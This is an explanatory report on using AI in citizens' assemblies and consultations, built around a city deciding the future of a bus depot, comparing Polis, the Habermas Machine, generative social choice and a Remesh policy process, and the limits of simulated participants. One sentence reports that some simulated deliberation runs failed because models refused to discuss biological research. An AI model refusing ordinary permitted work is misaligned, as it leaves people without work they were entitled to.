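# Piloting collective decision systems that include AI: design, evaluation and institutional authority

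## The parts of a collective decision system and where AI enters

A collective decision system is a way for a group of people to settle a question that affects them all. Examples include elections, public consultations and party conferences. Since the late 2010s, governments, parties and companies have been adding artificial intelligence to such systems, mostly to translate or summarise what people write, and occasionally to lead a discussion or draft a shared text. An end-to-end collective decision system is the whole chain, from setting a question, through gathering and combining people's views, to a decision and the action that follows. The host institution is the body that commissions the process and receives its result. A pilot is a limited trial of the chain with real participants, a real question and a host institution that has said what it will do with the result.

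### A vacant site in eight stages

Suppose a city of 200,000 people owns an empty bus depot, and the council wants residents to help decide what to do with it. The process has eight stages: remit, recruitment, learning, gathering views, deliberation, combining views into a result, decision, and the institution's response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 report from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is the most systematic guide to what AI does in such a process. OECD staff collected 50 real cases from 22 countries and sorted them into nine applications, or kinds of task that an AI tool performs or supports.

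The council starts with the remit, which is the question it wants settled and the limits on the answer. Officials ask how the city should use the depot's two hectares, given that it will not sell the land and can spend at most €12 million. A broader question, such as "What should happen to the depot?", would invite answers the city cannot carry out. Officials and politicians traditionally write such questions themselves. AI can bring more people into the drafting through sensemaking, which means sorting and summarising many free-text contributions into themes and points of agreement or dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that co-financed the OECD report, lists agenda-setting before a deliberation among the uses of these tools.

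For recruitment, the council chooses a citizens' assembly, a group of residents picked by lot who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually balance it so that the group matches the population. Many people decline, so organisers can't simply draw 50 names from the register. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes the two steps they use instead. They invite a large random sample, and an algorithm then draws the panel from those who volunteer. Sending the invitations also takes planning. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities and still give every resident an equal chance of an invitation.

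The city posts 10,000 letters and 400 people volunteer. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that such pools are usually highly self-selected, demographically and ideologically. If 300 of the 400 have a university degree but only half of the city's adults do, a panel of 25 graduates and 25 non-graduates matches the city, but each graduate in the pool has a one in twelve chance of selection and each non-graduate a one in four chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents software that keeps these chances as close to equal as the demand for a representative panel allows. None of the OECD's nine applications covers this step. AI helps with peripheral tasks, such as translating the invitation. Quotas also cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded. If the people who answer the letter care more about parks than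 those who don't, a panel balanced by age and education will still lean towards parks.

The assembly meets for two weekends and spends the first one learning. Planners, a soil engineer and a housing charity give talks, and members receive a printed briefing, much as they would have twenty years ago. AI tools can now rewrite the briefing in plainer language, a use the OECD calls information development. Swindon's council in England built a tool that turns technical documents into an easy-to-read format for people with learning disabilities. Simulation tools can also draw the options. In 2023 Helsinki used an image generator called UrbanistAI with residents and local businesses to picture new uses for three central streets, a task similar to deciding what to do with the depot. The pictures need care because a sunlit park next to a grey housing block could bias members before the discussion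 starts.

Meanwhile the council opens the question to everyone, and 3,000 residents send in views. Councils used to collect such views through surveys, hearings and comment forms alone. AI now transcribes speech, translates between languages, filters out spam and abuse, and guides people through the process by chat. In 2019 the Swiss city of Lugano collected and analysed about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles with a tool that accepted spoken contributions. AI can also conduct interviews. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built a voice interviewer, described in *AI and Collective Decisions*, that holds 45-minute conversations and asks follow-up questions. It completed more than 90 interviews in two days.

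On the second weekend the 50 members deliberate: they weigh reasons together and may change their minds. The usual advice, which the OECD repeats, is to split an assembly into groups of six to eight. That gives seven tables, each with a human facilitator. Doing the same for all 3,000 online contributors would take more than 400 facilitators. AI facilitation is an attempt to let more people deliberate without needing more human facilitators. In a Chilean exercise in 2021, with 514 participants over three days, an automated facilitator shared out speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk.

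Someone must then turn the discussion and comments into a result. Before AI, staff read and sorted every contribution by hand. According to the OECD, a British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months on average. Sensemaking tools shorten this work, and some systems also draft a group statement, a text meant to express what the participants can jointly accept. In the depot case, 38 of the 50 assembly members vote to recommend affordable homes on half of the land and a park on the other half.

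The council debates the recommendation and decides by vote. No application in the typology performs this step. The OECD assumes that elected representatives make the final decision, though an authority can commit in advance to how closely it will follow the result.

The last part is uptake, which is how the host institution responds to the result: it adopts, amends, rejects or ignores it. This council adopts the housing, shrinks the park by a third because the soil costs more to clean than expected, and publishes its reasons. Many institutions do not respond this fully, and public expectations are low. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. AI can help to publicise a result. For example, the CESE, a French advisory body, put the records of a citizens' convention on the end of life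 into a tool that anyone can question in ordinary language. But AI cannot make a council respond, and the OECD finds agreement in the research that neither AI nor any other digital tool can repair the disconnection between participation and decisions.

### Which uses are common

The OECD sorts tools by task into nine applications. The table matches these to the stages of the depot case and gives the number of cases that Bertelsmann Stiftung reports for each application.

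| Application | What the tools do | Cases (of 50) | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Sort, cluster and summarise text | 15 | Combining views; also remit and response |
| Virtual assistance | Answer questions in a chat | 9 | Learning, gathering views |
| Translation | Carry text between languages | 8 | Recruitment, learning, gathering views |
| Facilitation | Run or support live discussion | 4 | Deliberation |
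| Simulation | Picture or model the options | 3 | Learning |
| Moderation | Filter spam and abuse | 3 | Gathering views |
| Transcription | Turn speech into text and text into speech | 3 | Gathering views, deliberation |
| Participation architecture | Provide platforms that map opinions and structure debate | 3 | Gathering and combining views |
| Information development | Draft and adapt texts and images | 2 | Learning, response |

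Sensemaking, virtual assistance and translation make up 32 of the 50 cases. All three save staff time or make a process easier to join, and a city can add them to a consultation it already runs. Facilitation and participation architecture, which change how people talk to one another, account for seven cases, even though researchers and practitioners are strongly interested in using AI to scale up deliberation. Tools that act for a person, by voicing opinions the person chose beforehand, appear in the report only as a future possibility. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an early example, a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users.

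These figures are a rough guide to practice. OECD staff found the cases through desk research and state that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. The count gives each case a single label, although many tools do several jobs, and it does not measure whether the tools worked. Most of the adoption the OECD found was ad hoc or in pilots, and local governments led it.

### Fishkin's trilemma

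Interest in scaling up deliberation comes from an old problem. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reformers want mass participation, deliberation and political equality (everyone's views counting the same), but that pursuing any two tends to undermine the third. A referendum on the depot would give every adult an equal vote, but most voters would have spent little time on the question. Open public meetings could let large numbers of people discuss it, but they would draw people with free evenings and strong opinions. The citizens' assembly offers deliberation and, through the lottery, equality, but it leaves out 199,950 residents.

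Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, say the usual choice is between meaningful deliberation for the few and superficial participation for the many. They argue that AI can ease this trade-off by cheaply extending three expensive jobs to each additional person: prompting people to reflect, synthesising what they write, and moderating their discussions. Each of these once needed trained staff. Now the extra cost is mostly computing, and the price of computing for a task of given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

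That argument concerns the organiser's costs, not the time participants give. Enríquez and colleagues themselves hold that the work of understanding other views and revising one's own cannot be shortened without losing what makes deliberation valuable. If each assembly member gives 24 hours over two weekends, involving 3,000 residents in the same way takes 72,000 hours of their time. AI could replace the 400 facilitators without reducing those hours. The residents able to give that much time would not be a cross-section of the city, so political equality would still depend on recruitment.

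Some organisers instead divide the work between a small assembly and the wider public. The Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 German process on disinformation, paired an assembly of 120 randomly selected people with an online platform that had nearly 424,000 participants, according to the OECD. The online participants proposed themes, commented on draft recommendations and voted on the final ones. This design gives many people some influence over a deliberation that only a few of them experience in full.

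### Testing a stage and testing the chain

A developer can test a sensemaking tool in an afternoon by running it on comments from an old consultation and comparing its themes with the ones analysts found by hand. The test is worth doing because a tool that fails on old comments should not be used in a pilot. But it only checks whether the output is right for a given set of comments, not how those comments were collected or how the themes are used afterwards.

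Suppose the council had skipped the assembly and relied on the 3,000 comments. Half of the city's adults rent and half own their homes; 80% of renters and 30% of owners want housing on the site, so support across the city is 55%. But owners write more and send four out of every five comments. Among the comments, support for housing is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. Even if a tool summarised every comment correctly, the council would read that most people do not want housing. The 15-point gap arises entirely in recruitment, before the tool is used, so improving the tool would not close it.

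Cambridge, England, used a sensemaking tool in a 2024 consultation on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods, and the council's consultation team estimated that it saved about half of the analysis time. That estimate is useful for judging analysts' workload, but it is not evidence that the residents who replied were representative of their neighbours or that their replies changed the rules. The tool would have saved just as much time if nobody had been obliged to respond to the report.

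Success at one stage can harm the others. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in decision systems generally, therefore argues for judging a tool by its contribution to the whole system as well as its accuracy. This harm could arise in consultations. If analysis becomes cheaper, departments may hold more of them, and the OECD warns that overlapping consultations already tire the public and reduce participation. A test of the whole process would detect this, but it needs real residents, a question still to be decided and enough time to see what the host institution does. Evidence from such tests is scarce. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour the technology, conclude that its components can work in carefully designed settings, but do not claim that they already work reliably across deployments.

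### Supporting a decision and making one

In every stage of the depot case, people made the decisions and AI helped them. Many writers argue that AI should keep to that supporting role. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decision-making, partly because models make mistakes. They also argue that some parts of democracy have value apart from their results, and that this value is lost when a machine performs them for us. They add that where people are unequal and disagree deeply, they need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, which a model's prediction of what people want cannot replace. Lazar and Manuali see a role for language models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

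Enríquez and colleagues agree, and also distinguish between tools used within the process. They argue that a tool that finds agreement among statements people have written supports deliberation, while one that writes the consensus statement risks replacing it, because the participants may never have done the reasoning that the text expresses. This distinction is contested, since a human facilitator also drafts texts for a group, and participants can reject a machine's draft as they can a person's.

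The same software can often either support people's decisions or replace their votes, depending on how the institution uses the output. Fulay and colleagues built a system that predicts from each interview how strongly the person supports a proposal, and places everyone on a chart so that participants can explore one another's experiences. Users can correct a prediction they think is wrong. Used this way, the system supports participants, but it would replace the residents' votes if a council added up the predictions instead of holding a vote.

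AI can also shape a decision without formally making one. Enríquez and colleagues cite research finding that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the input. Suppose 40 of the 3,000 comments on the depot come from people who live in vans on the site. If the sensemaking tool files those comments under "other", the assembly never discusses where those people will go. The councillors still make the decision themselves, but they do not know that the question came up.

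## Choosing an AI method for turning many opinions into one result

In the depot case, the council has to turn 3,000 comments and the views of 50 assembly members into something it can act on. Researchers have tested four methods for this step with real participants, and each produces a different kind of result. Polis produces a map of opinion groups. The Habermas Machine produces a single text. Generative social choice produces a short list of statements, each meant for a different part of the public. A process built on the platform Remesh produces a policy, which is then put to a public vote. Most of the tests took place in 2024 or earlier and used language models weaker than current ones, and later work has found faults in some of the methods.

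### Mapping opinion with Polis

Polis, an open-source platform begun in 2012, lets people vote on one another's short statements. The organiser starts a conversation with some statements, such as "The depot should become affordable housing". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can add new ones of up to 140 characters each. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, writes on its page *Opinion Groups* that the aim is to show participants where they stand in relation to others and to bring out points of common ground.

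The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills the gaps with each statement's average vote. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which voters differ most, and places everyone on a chart where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides them into two to five opinion groups. Because the calculation uses only the votes and not the text of the statements, it can handle thousands of participants without a language model, but it can't take into account the reasons for their votes.

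Polis ranks statements by bridging, which means support across groups that usually disagree. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as the share of voters who agree with a statement in each group, multiplied together across groups. Suppose 1,000 residents vote and the software finds a group of 900 and a group of 100. Statement A has 80% support in both groups, while statement B has 95% in the large group and 30% in the small one. A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.285, so A ranks higher even though B has more support overall (88.5% compared with 80%).

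| | Large group (900) | Small group (100) | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |
| Statement B | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 |

B has more total support, but A has the higher bridging score. The real formula also adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes, which pulls the agreement rates of statements with few votes towards one half. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score to counter the tyranny of the majority, and a single small group united against a statement can keep its score low. This is useful for finding proposals to discuss, but using the score to make decisions would give a tenth of the voters something close to a veto.

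The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had instead split the same 1,000 people into two halves with 50 members of the minority in each, B would have won without anyone changing their vote. B would have had 88.5% support in both halves and a score of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for A.

The opinion groups that Polis reports are not very stable. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the one before, so the final groups depend partly on earlier updates. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where he could make the comparison. He does not argue that his numbers are more correct. But Polis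 always looks for at least two groups, and it reported exactly two in three quarters of the conversations, so a finding that "residents fall into two camps" may reflect the software's minimum more than the residents' opinions.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) tested the Polis method on approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which voters could support several candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, from voters across the spectrum, yet Polis ranked him 11th of 12 for bridging. The researchers then deleted votes to imitate a Polis conversation, in which people see only a fraction of the statements. With fewer than half the votes left, the Polis ranking diverged from the ranking based on full data. When they also imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the two rankings were negatively correlated at the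 lowest levels of data. Public Polis datasets typically contain about 15% of the possible votes, which is within the range where the method did badly. But the test is harsher than real use, because 15% of 12 votes is only about two per voter, while Polis participants usually cast around 30.

Remesh measures bridging by the lowest level of support in any group, rather than by multiplying the groups' support levels. Suppose homeowners make up 70% of voters and renters 30%, and two proposals each have 60% support overall. In both groups, 60% support the first proposal, while all renters and only 43% of owners support the second. Multiplication gives the first proposal 0.36 and the second 0.43, so the second ranks higher even though most owners do not support it. The lowest-group rule gives them 0.60 and 0.43, so the first ranks higher.

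Blair and colleagues propose scores that treat every other statement as a possible dividing line between voters, rather than relying on one fixed set of groups. For each statement, they check how well a proposal does among those who approve and those who disapprove of it, then average the results. One version uses an adjustable mean. If a share *w* of voters is on one side, and support is *a*₁ on that side and *a*₂ on the other, the score for that split is (*w*·*a*₁ᵖ + (1 − *w*)·*a*₂ᵖ)^(1/*p*). At *p* = 1 this is total support, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest-group rule. For the split of 900 and 100, statement B scores 0.885 at *p* = 1 and 0.78 at *p* = −1, just below A's constant 0.80. An organiser can choose how much extra weight a minority gets, and has to state that choice. Missing votes affected these scores much less than the Polis score, but the evidence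 comes from reanalysing old votes, not from a new consultation.

The organiser's choices shape the map too. In Gelauff's data, the median organiser wrote 23 statements before opening the conversation, and organisers rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where organisers let in few new ones, and on 15% where they let in many. In both cases the typical first visit lasted under four minutes, which gave participants time to record their reactions but little time to change their minds.

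The order in which participants see statements is also a design decision. Polis normally shows well-liked statements more often. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, if the two divide the groups equally. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal priority, so conversations run in those months did not follow the documented method. Gelauff advises organisers to clean the votes and run their own analysis once voting has closed.

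Polis works best as preparation for a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a deliberation on AI regulation that the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan held in December 2024. vTaiwan first collected votes from 104 people online. Three days later, 44 people met in Taipei, where moderators used the opinion groups to invite people with different views to explain their reasons.

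### Writing one text with the Habermas Machine

Unlike a map, the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement that the council can adopt. Google DeepMind researchers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of it with small groups in the United Kingdom.

Suppose five neighbours each write a paragraph on whether the city should build housing on the depot site. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements. Another model, trained on people's past rankings, uses each neighbour's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts, in effect creating five very limited simulated participants. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one draft. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the system repeats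 this to obtain four drafts, which the neighbours then rank themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. The neighbours critique the winner, the system uses their critiques to write revised statements, and they rank again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs to find a broadly acceptable one. Suppose two neighbours prefer housing on the whole site, then a mix, then a park. Two others have the opposite order. The fifth prefers the mix, then housing, then the park. The mix beats both housing and the park by three to two, so it wins, although only one person put it first. The method has a further step for cases where no draft beats all the others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*,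 report that removing parts of the system one at a time showed that this simulated election did most to raise people's endorsement of the statements.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants, all of them in the UK according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest, with just over 56% preferring the AI statement according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The human mediators also had an easy task, combining at most five opinions in a few minutes. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about how AI would perform against a facilitator who spends a weekend with a table of assembly members.

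The 2024 paper found that groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing their opinions. The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with participants who matched the UK population demographically. The results were similar, and groups moved towards shared positions on some topics. However, groups can converge on a mistake, and the machine does not check facts. If all five neighbours wrongly believe that the depot's soil is clean, nothing in the procedure will correct them.

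An analysis of the texts suggested that the first statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them. After the critiques, the machine tended to give minority views more than their share. Some organisers would welcome this, because dissenters use the critiques to say what the draft left out, but they should tell participants about it.

Later work has concentrated on two weaknesses. One is that the voting rule offers minorities little protection. If three of the five neighbours put the same draft first, it wins, however strongly the other two object. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes a guarantee based on proportional vetoes. Roughly, this means two people out of five could rule out the 40% of possible statements they like least. The Habermas Machine could use a voting rule that always satisfies this guarantee, or organisers could use the guarantee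 to compare rules.

The other weakness is scale. The experiments never put more than five people in a group, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a much larger group might get a short, bland statement. They suggest further research on working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then combine the tables' statements ten at a time until one remained. This could leave out the views of small minorities. If the council divided its 3,000 commenters this way, the 40 people who live in vans on the site could each end up at a different table, and their concern might be left out in the first round.

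Some critics object to the goal of consensus rather than the technique used to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. On this view, a system that searches for the most acceptable wording may hide a disagreement that participants need to face. The objection is strongest when the institution mainly needs to know about the disagreement, and weaker when a committee must agree on a text by a deadline and members can still reject the draft.

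### A list of statements with a guarantee

When people hold opposed views, the institution may learn more from several clear statements than from one compromise. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing such a list, called a slate, and proves a guarantee about whom the slate represents.

For example, the method might choose a slate of five statements to represent 100 participants. Each person answers open questions in writing and rates some example statements. A language model then drafts new statements and predicts how well any statement would capture a given person's view. In the first round, the method looks for a statement that 20 people would rate highly, scoring each candidate by the lowest rating among those 20. It adds the best statement to the slate, assigns those 20 people to it, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After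 five rounds, everyone has been assigned to a statement.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let *N* be the set of *n* participants, *k* the number of statements on the slate *W*, and *U* the set of all possible statements. Let *uᵢ*(α) be how well statement α captures the view of person *i*. The slate satisfies the guarantee if there is a way ω to assign everyone to a statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group *S* ⊆ *N*, statement α ∈ *U* and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

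- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *uᵢ*(α) ≥ θ for every person *i* in *S*
- *uᵢ*(ω(*i*)) < θ for every person *i* in *S*

Suppose a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and some possible statement would satisfy all its members to a certain level. Then at least one member must already have a statement that satisfies them to that level. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to qualify.

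To prove this, suppose the slate failed a group of 20, meaning they would all rate some statement at 5 or higher, but each rates their assigned statement below 5. When the method first set aside a member of this group, all 20 were still available, so it could have picked their shared statement. The method always picks the statement whose lowest rating among its 20 people is highest, so everyone it set aside in that round must have rated their assigned statement at 5 or higher. That includes the member of the group, which contradicts the assumption.

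The guarantee applies only to groups that are large enough, and it ensures only that at least one member of each is satisfied. With the council's 3,000 commenters and a slate of five statements, a group needs 600 people to qualify. The 40 van dwellers would qualify only if the slate had at least 75 statements. Choosing the number of statements therefore determines how small a minority can be and still be guaranteed representation.

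The proof also assumes that the language model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. Fish and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, met these assumptions. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and when two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. It wrote good statements for a given set of people but was poor at deciding which people belonged together, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to form the groups.

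In August 2024, researchers ran a pilot on abortion policy with 100 US residents, then asked a new sample of 100 to rate the five statements. They assigned 20 of the new participants to each statement so as to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That figure measures agreement with the assigned statement, not with the whole slate. Three statements favoured abortion rights, one opposed them and one took a position in between, so most people would reject at least one.

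A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, and 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The methods differed more clearly among people whom the slates served badly. The researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement on the other slate. The largest such group had nine members for the simple slate and five for the researchers' own slate. Neither group reached the 20 members needed to violate the guarantee, but the researchers could not rule out a violation by a statement that nobody had tested.

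*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation (2025)* relaxes the assumption of perfect answers and shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes mistakes. If no predicted rating is off by more than β, and each draft falls short of the best possible one by at most δ, a large enough group can miss out by at most 2β + δ. If β and δ are both half a point, that is 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. Errors in how the model handles group sizes and statement lengths also increase the size a group needs to be for the guarantee to cover it. These limits depend on the model's worst errors, but the abortion pilot measured average errors, so an organiser cannot calculate the guarantee from the pilot's figures.

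The 2025 paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a budget. Each statement uses up part of the budget, which could be measured in words, and each group is entitled to a share in proportion to its size. In a 1,500-word summary, the 40 van dwellers would be entitled to 20 words. That is enough for "People live in vans on this site and need somewhere to go", which a slate of five long statements could have left out.

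Organisers do not have to trust the language model's predictions, because they can check the finished slate without using the model. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. If a large enough group prefers one of those statements in a way that violates the guarantee, the organiser rejects the slate. This check requires a second round of participation.

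### From open answers to a policy

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that, unlike these methods, takes a large group from a question to a detailed set of rules. Konya and colleagues used it three times with the US public as part of an OpenAI grant programme, asking how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and questions about wars and conflicts.

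Each run began with 250 to 300 people on Remesh. Participants read background material, answered open questions, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. A model predicted how they would have voted on the answers they did not see. The software then selected the answers with the highest support in their least supportive demographic group, and GPT-4 turned these into 30 to 40 draft clauses. Each clause also received a score for how well public opinion justified it. For example, if an answer had 60% support in its least supportive group, and GPT-4 judged that it backed the clause with a strength of 0.8, the clause scored 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8). Staff picked 7 to 15 clauses to form the first version of the policy.

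Experts then suggested changes. A doctor, for example, pointed out that "trusted sources" was undefined, so staff added a ranking of medical evidence, with professional guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. A new sample of 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. Finally, 1,000 more people read the policy with those reasons and voted on each clause and on the whole.

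| Policy | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |

The vaccine result is the most impressive because the team chose the topic as a hard test, and at least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported the policy. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, which covers only participant recruitment, not staff and expert time.

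High support is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters had no rival policy to compare with the one they were shown and many clauses were hard to oppose. A ban on generating fake news about wars won 91% support. The doctor's ranking of evidence, the kind of rule that makes a policy usable, won 64%, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. Support for each policy also rose after people had voted on its clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues read this as a sign of deliberation, but people who have just approved a dozen clauses may also find it awkward to reject the whole policy.

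The sample also underrepresented Hispanic people, who made up 7% of participants but 19% of the population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general. Staff made many of the decisions that shaped the text, including which clauses went into the first draft and which experts to invite. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their process cannot settle a question on which there is no consensus.

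They describe the work as an end-to-end proof of concept. It ran from question to vote, which few projects had done by 2023, but no institution had promised to adopt the policies, so the process ended without a decision. Later research also casts doubt on the method used to find agreement. Blair and colleagues argue that any single set of groups can miss a division that matters. On the depot question, renters and owners might be more sharply divided than any groups defined by age, gender or party, and a search across those three groupings would miss that division.

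### Which method fits which decision

No published study compares all four methods on the same question. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by the Polis summary. This is a reason to consider a slate when an institution wants to show people that it has understood them. It is less clear whether elaborate methods are better than a plain request to a language model. In 2024 the Habermas Machine's small, specially trained ranking model beat a large general one, but in the abortion pilot plain GPT-4o came close to the full method. Current models are much stronger, so an organiser should repeat the comparison before paying for a complex system.

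| What the institution needs | Suitable method | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among fixed options | An ordinary ballot | Use the AI methods only to prepare the options |
| One text for a small group | Habermas Machine | Tested with up to five people; does not check facts |
| A policy text for a large public | The Remesh process | Needs an area of broad agreement, and a rival text at the final vote |
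| A map of who disagrees about what | Polis | Recalculate the groups from the final votes |
| A readable account of opposing positions | Generative social choice | The number of statements sets the size of the smallest protected group |

If the council has three costed plans for the depot, it should let people vote on them. Using a language model to predict their votes adds error and saves little effort. A bridging score can help earlier, when the council is choosing which of 200 suggestions to cost. Once three plans are left, the council could publish support by group next to the totals and take responsibility for how it weighs the two.

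If the council needs a written statement, the size of the group matters most when choosing a method. The Habermas Machine is a reasonable model for an assembly table of seven, which is only slightly larger than the groups in its experiments and whose members can read the draft and reject it. For guidelines that will affect thousands of people, the Remesh process is a better model, especially its expert review and its vote by people who had no part in the drafting.

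If the council does not yet know what people disagree about, it should start by mapping their opinions. Polis is cheap to run and can handle many participants, but it breaks opinions into single sentences. A slate shows whole positions but asks more of participants, who spent a median of 26 minutes on the abortion survey. The council could also use both, with Polis open to everyone and a slate drawn from the longer answers of a representative sample.

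The council should publish the rule for picking a winner before anyone votes, whichever method it chooses. Statement B wins on total support and statement A wins on bridging, so an official who chose the rule after seeing the votes would also be choosing the winner.

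## What simulations and online experiments leave untested

Before the council uses its chosen method on residents, it can test the method on paid volunteers recruited online or on simulated participants, which are language models asked to answer as a given person or type of person would. Both tests are quick, cheap and low-risk, but neither shows how people behave when the result will affect them.

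### What simulation is good for

A simulation can find software faults even if the simulated people are nothing like real residents. The council could load 3,000 invented comments, some blank, some duplicated and some in Polish, and check what happens to each one.

Simulations can reveal design faults before residents take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first used invented people to test AI delegates, which are agents that deliberate on behalf of real people who have instructed them. In 1,000 simulated discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every discussion stopped at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. Later, 53 of 6,000 runs failed because models refused to discuss biological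 research.

Simulation also makes it easy to compare aggregation rules, because every rule can work from the same input. *Habermolt* compares ten ways of turning the opinions in a deliberation into one statement. Two language models estimated whether each participant's agent would prefer the statement to a plain summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it set out what to do. The platform's own method, in which agents write and rank candidate statements, was the most representative according to both models, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for clarity about action. A single prompt asking for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9.

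The two judges disagreed about whether the more specific statements represented the participants. Compared with the plain summary, these statements won 26% of one judge's clear verdicts and 87% of the other's. A comparison like this can narrow ten methods to two or three, but people should make the final choice.

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to practise with real people. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of simulating the crowd at a large event to find weak points in the evacuation plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with emergency planners, one of whom explained that the simulation led to changes in procedure but not in the policy of protecting life and property. A council could similarly rehearse for a morning when a campaign group sends 10,000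 comments in an hour. The rehearsal would have to be plausible but would not have to predict what residents will say.

### Language models in place of residents

Predicting what residents will say is much harder. In silicon sampling, researchers give a language model the profile of a person, such as a 34-year-old woman who rents in the city centre, and ask it to answer a survey as that person. They repeat this for many profiles and treat the answers as a sample of the population.

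Simulating people's responses can work well for averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The simulated answers reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability with which people repeat their own answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study of 70 experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the real effects.

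High average accuracy can hide large errors about a minority. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 residents wants housing on the depot site. Of these, 900 have settled homes and 100 live in temporary accommodation.

| Group | Real support | Predicted support | Error in points | People predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled homes (900) | 54% | 56% | +2 | 87% |
| Temporary accommodation (100) | 90% | 60% | −30 | 70% |
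| Everyone (1,000) | 57.6% | 56.4% | −1.2 | 85% |

The model correctly predicts the views of about 85% of people, and its estimate of total support is off by about one percentage point. Among settled residents, it misclassifies 69 opponents as supporters and 51 supporters as opponents, so most of the errors cancel out. Among people in temporary accommodation, all 30 errors count supporters as opponents. The council would think this group only slightly more supportive of housing than everyone else, when nearly all of its members want it.

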